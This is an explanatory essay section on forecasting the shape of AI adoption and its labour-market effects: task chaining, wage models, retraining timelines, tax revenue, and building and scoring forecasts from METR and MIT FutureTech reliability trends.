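A firm also has to decide where people should check work as it passes from one step to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this decision. In the model, a firm can let AI do several steps in a row, called a "chain", and have a person check only the final result. This saves checking time, but a mistake at any step means the AI has to redo the whole chain.

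Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person five minutes. Starting the AI and checking its result takes one minute per attempt, whether it does one step or ten. The table shows the quickest arrangement at different success rates.

| AI success rate per step | Quickest arrangement | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Person does every step | 50 minutes |
| 60% | Five chains of two steps | 13.9 minutes |
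| 80% | Two chains of five steps | 6.1 minutes |
| 90% | One chain of ten steps | 2.9 minutes |
| 99% | One chain of ten steps | 1.1 minutes |

Any success rate below 20% is useless to this firm, so AI could improve for years without any effect. At about 87%, one chain becomes quicker than two, and the firm no longer needs anyone in the middle of the process. If two people had split the work there, one of their jobs would disappear after the success rate rose by a percentage point or two. The June version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* links this to the "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology brings little benefit until firms reorganise around it.

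The order of the steps also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a job has ten steps, five easy for AI and five nearly impossible. The job takes 26 minutes if the easy steps come together, because one check covers all five, and 30 minutes if easy and hard steps alternate. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how people use Anthropic's models. People tend to use AI for neighbouring steps, and workers hand less of their work to AI in occupations where the suitable steps are scattered. But GPT produced the order of steps for each occupation, so this evidence is only suggestive.

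Reorganisation can lower pay even where AI is slow. In another of the paper's examples, a task takes five hours for a worker with a skill level of 5, and pay is proportional to skill. AI succeeds only once in eight attempts, but each attempt needs just one hour from a worker with a skill level of 1. With AI, the task takes eight hours instead of five, but its labour cost falls from 25 to 8, and the skilled worker loses the job to someone who earns a fifth as much per hour.

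These jumps happen inside individual firms. Firms use the same AI in different ways, so they reorganise at different times, and Demirer and colleagues show that the total across firms can look like the smooth production function of an ordinary economic model. Workers could therefore go through sudden changes that never appear in national statistics.

### If most tasks fall within a few years

Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation* that automation has two opposing effects on wages. It lowers costs, which raises demand for the work people still do, but it also takes tasks away from them. If AI takes over nearly all tasks quickly, the second effect is likely to outweigh the first and lower wages.

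In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which tasks differ in complexity and computers can handle more complex ones as they improve. The result depends mainly on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. People always have work and wages can rise forever if there is no limit and automation is slow enough. If there is a limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. Wages can fall before then if automation outpaces investment in the equipment people need to be productive. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), which compares several such studies, gives growth of about 18% a year for Korinek and Suh's paper. It reports that wages fall by about 85% in their baseline scenario for AGI, with everybody still employed.

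Restrepo reached a similar conclusion about the long run in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Once computers can do all valuable work, a worker can't earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If the computing needed to do an accountant's job cost $15,000 a year, no firm would pay an accountant more than that. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. People may still have jobs, but mostly in work that growth doesn't depend on.

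Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates investment in computing, the automation that this computing allows, and economic growth together. One constant parameter, similar to *σ* above, sets how much human and AI work depend on each other. The designers acknowledge that the real relationship is more complex and probably changes over time. They also leave out rules that stop AI from doing certain jobs, so the model has no reliability threshold set by a regulator.

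The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) produces something between waves and a single date. AI needs data to get good at a task, and doing the task produces more data. A "core" of sectors with plenty of shared data can automate quickly, while the "periphery" waits until useful data reaches it. The last tasks are automated very slowly, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as it took to reach 10%.

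This model also reverses the usual view that weak links protect workers. When tasks depend heavily on each other, firms need more output from the tasks AI does badly. Workers doing those tasks produce the data AI needs to learn them, so they in effect train their replacements. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, even if growth explodes. When tasks are easier to substitute for one another, automation can stay incomplete and wages can keep rising.

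### Time to retrain, and somewhere to go

The same number of people could lose their jobs under each shape, but how long they spend out of work differs greatly. Suppose AI displaces 60 million of an economy's 100 million workers, and employers and colleges can move 6 million people a year into new work.

| Shape | Displaced each year | Most people waiting at once | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
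| Smooth curve over 12 years | 5 million | None | None |
| Three waves, five years apart, each lasting two years | 10 million during a wave | 8 million | 1.3 years |
| Single date, spread over two years | 30 million | 48 million | 8 years |

The example assumes that new work exists, which is most doubtful if AI becomes reliable enough for every sector on a single date. After an early wave, people can move to sectors that require higher reliability, where pay rises in the weak-link models. But if waves are four years apart, someone who spends two years retraining for the next sector in line gets only two years of work there before AI reaches it. Training longer for a sector that AI will reach much later may be better.

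Mertens and colleagues make a related argument about how AI capability grows. In a rising tide, success rates climb together on most tasks for years before AI can replace workers. This gives people warning, but few kinds of work stay safe for long. The warning is also easy to miss, because a sector that requires a high success rate may have no layoffs until AI has almost reached that rate. A crashing wave gives less warning but leaves most other work untouched, so displaced workers have more kinds of work to move into.

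Some people will lose income even if they find another job at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that automation tends to target jobs that pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, which makes the wage losses larger. High pay also lowers the reliability AI needs to break even, because replacing a well-paid worker saves more money. If mistakes are equally expensive in two jobs, the better-paid job should be automated first.

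### Investment and tax revenue

If adoption comes in successive waves, investors can concentrate on the sectors where AI is about to become reliable enough to deploy, and use the profits to invest in the next sectors. If they expect a single date, computing power is the better investment, because it could soon do almost any kind of work.

Owning the machines won't necessarily be lucrative while the tasks people do still limit output. Jones notes that computers are everywhere, but their falling price has kept computing's share of US output below 5%. In his model with Tonetti, capital's share of income falls towards zero if some tasks always need people, stays at a little over a third if the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and reaches 100% if every task is automated.

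A fall in wages as a share of income would quickly affect governments that rely on taxing them. Suppose wages make up 60% of income and the government taxes them at 30%, while it taxes profits and other capital income at 15%. Its revenue is 24% of income. If the wage share falls to 10%, revenue drops to 16.5% of income, and the economy would have to grow by about 45% for the government to collect as much as before. That might not take long on the fastest growth paths, but displaced workers would need support immediately, possibly before output had grown at all.

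### Preparing for the wrong shape

A government that prepares for waves and gets a single date will have paid people to retrain for jobs that disappear before the training ends, and its unemployment fund will probably be far too small. One that expects a single date and gets waves may neglect the first groups to lose their jobs, because it is saving for a crisis still a decade away.

Individuals face the same problem. Suppose a student needs ten years to become a surgeon. If AI can do nearly all work in eight years, the training is wasted. If surgery is in the last wave, 20 years away, the student gets ten years of work, possibly at very high pay. If enough students believed in the early date and were wrong, surgeons would be in short supply just when they had become one of the weak links.

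Some measures are useful whether AI is adopted in successive waves or at one final date, such as unemployment benefits that expand automatically when job losses rise, and a tax system that can shift from taxing wages to taxing capital. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Firms must automate most of the links to make large gains, while an attacker can do great harm by breaking one, for example by hacking the financial system. So slow growth in output is a poor reason to delay preparing for misuse.

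### What the labour market shows so far

The best-known sign of displacement is a fall in employment among young workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford analysed records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

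Other researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which would also hurt young programmers most. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of US occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it had in the early years of the internet. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, even in exposed occupations.

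These findings are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that stops hiring juniors barely changes total employment for several years. Junior jobs may also contain fewer tasks, and a senior colleague already checks much of the work, so one would expect AI to replace juniors first.

The data can't yet show which of the three shapes adoption will take. A fall in junior hiring could be the first wave, the start of a long smooth curve, or the result of AI doing the small part of the work it can manage before a single date for the rest. Only data from later years would distinguish them, and differences in output may take much longer to appear. On Jones and Tonetti's slow path, incomes are practically the same for the next 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or leaves some to people forever.

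## Building and scoring a forecast

Since the evidence so far fits all three shapes of adoption, a useful forecast gives each shape a probability and lists the events that would change those probabilities.

### From a task set to a shape

A forecaster can work in six steps:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a standard of success, such as text-based office tasks done as well as an average worker would do them.
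2. Group the tasks by the reliability employers require, and give each group a range, such as 98% to 99.5%, instead of a single bar.
3. Fit a trend to the log-odds of success on those tasks.
4. Choose a range of adoption lags for each group.
5. Draw one value from every range, calculate the adoption curve, and repeat this thousands of times.
6. Count how many of the curves have separate waves, how many rise almost at once, and how many climb slowly.

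In the last step, the forecaster has to examine each run's curve separately. If every run has two waves but they fall in different years from run to run, the average is a smooth curve that resembles none of them.

### Dates from two measured trends

The example below uses tasks that take about an hour and two equal groups of sectors, one requiring 99% reliability and the other 99.9%. Its dates and probabilities come from extending trends published by METR and MIT FutureTech far beyond the success rates that anyone has measured well. Neither organization published these dates or probabilities.

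Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. Dividing a gain by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, converts it to log-odds. A ten-point gain at 60% success is 0.10/0.24, or about 0.42 a year, close to the fitted value of 0.41. At the fitted rate, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes 5.6 years.

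The calculation for METR's trend starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. With METR's average slope of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, the model would succeed on about 90% of one-hour tasks. If horizons double three times a year, the log-odds rise by 1.8 a year and each additional nine of reliability takes 1.3 years. The flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data works out to 0.33 per doubling, so each nine would take 2.4 years at the same doubling rate.

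| Trend | Starting point | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 1.5-hour tasks | 70% in autumn 2025 | Early 2029 | Late 2034 | Mid-2040 |
| METR, one-hour tasks, slope 0.6 | 90% in February 2026 | February 2026 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| METR, one-hour tasks, slope 0.33 | 76% in February 2026 | Early 2027 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

Sampling error explains little of the difference, and the choice of tasks and graders explains far more. The 95% confidence interval for the MIT trend is about 0.37 to 0.45 a year, which means the trend reaches 99.9% between 2039 and 2042.

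The slope of 0.6 is probably the better guide to METR's tasks, because the flatter one pools strong and weak models. METR also found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. But Claude Opus 4.6's own curve gives 81% on one-hour tasks, not 90%, and starting from that figure would delay the later dates by four or five months.

More recent results fit three doublings a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. At three doublings a year, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 40 hours by September, when Astra came out.

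The 80% horizon may be much shorter on real work than on METR's tests. Naam estimates that it is about 9 minutes for internal tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If the horizon doubles three times a year, a factor of 33 would delay the dates for 99% and 99.9% reliability by 1.7 years each, so the gap between them would stay the same.

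A slower pace would widen the gap, and the OpenAI data give mixed evidence about the pace. The log-odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 1.8 a year, the same as METR's trend, but Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew slowly. Success on short tasks must therefore have improved less than success on long ones. This is a problem for sectors that require high reliability, because they will need near-perfect results on short tasks first.

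### Adding lags of two and ten years

Suppose lags in both groups average either two or ten years and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the average (six months for the short lags, two and a half years for the long ones). The table gives the year in which half of each group has adopted AI, and how far the yearly adoption rate drops between the two peaks.

| Trend | Two-year lag | Drop between peaks | Ten-year lag | Drop between peaks |
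|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Late 2036, mid-2042 | Almost 100% | Late 2044, mid-2050 | 4% |
| METR, slope 0.6 | Mid-2029, late 2030 | 16% | Mid-2037, late 2038 | None |
| METR, slope 0.33 | Mid-2031, early 2034 | 88% | Mid-2039, early 2042 | None |

With the slow MIT trend and short lags, adoption nearly stops for several years between the waves. The two groups merge into one curve with METR's trends and long lags. Long lags almost erase the waves on the MIT trend too, and a standard deviation of three years would erase them completely.

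The 99% group would adopt AI around 2037 under either the MIT trend with short lags or METR's steeper trend with long lags, so that date alone wouldn't show which trend was right.

### Reading off the shape

A forecaster needs a rule for classifying each adoption curve by shape. Under one possible rule, a curve counts as waves if the yearly adoption rate drops by at least 20% between peaks. A curve without such a drop counts as a single date if the middle 80% of adoption happens within five years, and as smooth if it takes longer.

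The bars are uncertain too, so suppose they are either one or two nines apart. With the three trends and two lags, that makes twelve combinations. If all twelve are equally likely, the chance of waves is 50%, of a smooth curve 42%, and of a single date 8%. The single date occurs only with METR's steeper slope, short lags and bars one nine apart.

These weights are only illustrative, but the spacing between the bars matters. Waves appear in two of the six combinations when the bars are one nine apart, and in four when they are two nines apart. Forecasters have studied AI trends in detail but have hardly measured the bars, so better data on what employers require might improve a forecast more than another year of benchmark results.

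### Other curves and changes of pace

The estimate of today's horizon is noisy, but the noise affects the forecast less than its size suggests. In March 2026, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers its estimate from 12 hours to just over 7, which delays the forecast date by only three months.

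The shape of the curve at high success rates matters more. On a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6, success on the one-hour task reaches 99% in spring 2028 and 99.9% in early 2030, 10 and 17 months later than on METR's curve. By early 2030, the 50% horizon would be 54,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work, which nobody could test directly.

METR also tried a Cauchy curve, on which failures become rare much more slowly. If this curve starts from the same 90%, the one-hour task reaches 99% in 2037 and 99.9% in the 2140s. The curve was not among the best at predicting unseen results, so it deserves a low weight. But even a small chance that it is right makes the late end of the forecast much later.

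The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. If growth fell back to threefold at the start of 2027, the date for 99.9% would move from late 2028 to spring 2030.

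Acceleration would affect the slow trend most. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimates the speed-up it found at Anthropic at 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the MIT trend ran 1.9 times as fast from 2027, in line with METR's central estimate, it would reach 99.9% in early 2034 instead of mid-2040. But the estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. A forecaster should therefore give acceleration a lower probability for teaching or management than for software.

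If reliability might hit a ceiling, some runs of the forecast will include sectors that never adopt unsupervised AI. If there is a 25% chance that success rates stop rising somewhere between 99% and 99.9%, sectors that need 99.9% will never adopt in a quarter of the runs. The forecaster then can't calculate an average adoption date for those sectors, but can still give percentiles. The median is the date by which adoption has happened in half of all runs, or two thirds of the runs in which it ever happens.

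### Questions that would distinguish the shapes

Forecasts improve only if people find out whether earlier ones were right, which can take years. The journalist Timothy Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about self-driving cars in 2010, and Lee won when it came due in March 2026 (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee, 2026). A good set of questions therefore includes some that resolve within a year or two.

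One such question is how well late-2026 models would do if MIT FutureTech repeated its survey. On 1.5-hour tasks, the study's trend gives 80% success at the end of 2026, while improvement at the pace METR has measured since autumn 2025 would give 96%. Graders who reject some good answers would lower both figures, but a result above 88% would still favour the faster trend.

A second question is whether any independent organisation will publish a test before 2030 in which an AI agent completes at least 3,000 different office tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, such a result would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. METR's steeper trend reaches that level in late 2028, and the MIT trend reaches it in 2040.

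The most direct question is how many months will pass between when a large US home insurer first lets AI settle claims under $1,000 without review and when the same insurer first does so for claims over $100,000. If a mistake on a large claim costs 100 times as much, the required reliability could be about two nines higher. On the MIT trend, AI would reach that level 11 years after it reached the level required for small claims. On METR's steeper trend, the gap would be only two and a half years.

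Two equal sectors form separate waves only if the gap between them is longer than two standard deviations of the adoption lags. If the lags follow a bell curve, that is the time adoption takes to go from 16% to 84% of the firms that will ever adopt. A forecaster can ask how long the gap and this rise in adoption will each be, and could use the answers to tell waves from a smooth curve even if people disagree about the theory of AI progress.

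All these questions need precise wording. "Unsupervised" could mean that at least 95% of decisions take effect without a person reviewing them first. Each question should also specify the source that will settle it and what happens if that source stops publishing or changes its method, as the Census Bureau did in 2025.

### Scoring a forecast of dates

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying 30%, and 0.30 for saying 0%.

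To make a distribution of dates scorable, the forecaster gives the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year. Each year's probability gets its own Brier score. The table compares two invented forecasts of when a sector will allow unsupervised AI. In this example, the sector allows it during 2029.

| By the end of | Fast forecast | Slow forecast | Happened? | Fast forecast's total penalty | Slow forecast's total penalty |
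|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 2% | No | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2028 | 50% | 5% | No | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 2029 | 80% | 10% | Yes | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 90% | 15% | Yes | 0.34 | 1.54 |

This method can score events that haven't happened yet, because every year that passes without the event counts as a 0. Leaving such events out would make the fast forecasts look too good, because only the early events would remain. But interim totals favour late forecasts, as the table shows for 2028, so nobody should declare a winner until the dates on which the forecasts disagree have passed.

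A single result is weak evidence about a forecaster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March these numbers already felt "much too conservative". If the reported horizon of one work week for GPT-6 Astra is right, the result so far is close to the top of her range. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see a result above the top of such a range one time in five.

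Forecasts about the same trend tend to come out right or wrong together, so ten forecasts of different software benchmarks may provide little more evidence than one. Questions about insurers, hospitals and courts test more of the forecast's assumptions.

### Weighting the shapes

Past data don't show which trend to use. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's results and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster can give several models weights. The probability of an event by a given year is then the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

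Averaging the dates instead would be misleading. If one model predicts 99.9% reliability in 2028 and another predicts it in 2040, the average is 2034, which is unlikely under both models.

The weights should change with the evidence. Suppose the fast and slow forecasts in the table start with equal weights, and the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028. That outcome had a 50% chance under the fast forecast and a 95% chance under the slow one. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability, then rescaling the weights to add up to one, lowers the fast forecast's weight to 34%. If the event then happens in 2029, which originally had a 30% chance under the fast forecast and a 5% chance under the slow one, the fast forecast's weight rises to 86%.

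### What to watch in the meantime

Failure rates on repeated runs are the earliest sign that AI is approaching a reliability threshold. Average success on a new benchmark is less useful, because developers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. The best data would come from repeating the same tasks every few months, running each one many times with varied wording, to see whether rare failures are disappearing or just moving to different tasks.

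Insurance terms give an outside estimate of the risk. If an insurer charges $2,000 a year for $1 million of cover and expects at least to break even, it must expect to pay out less than 0.2% of that amount in an average year. If the price fell for firms that don't review AI output, that would suggest their systems had become more reliable, but if it fell for every firm, the cause might just be more competition among insurers.

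Regulatory approvals matter mostly when they let AI act alone. In medicine, a forecaster would learn most from the few devices that report results without a doctor, and from whether regulators approve them for difficult X-rays as well as clearly normal ones.

The hours people spend reviewing each task are probably the best sign that supervised use is becoming unsupervised, though few companies publish them. Spending on AI is a poor substitute. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A fall in review hours is good evidence of reliability only if the mistakes found later don't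 increase, since a firm can also cut review by becoming careless.
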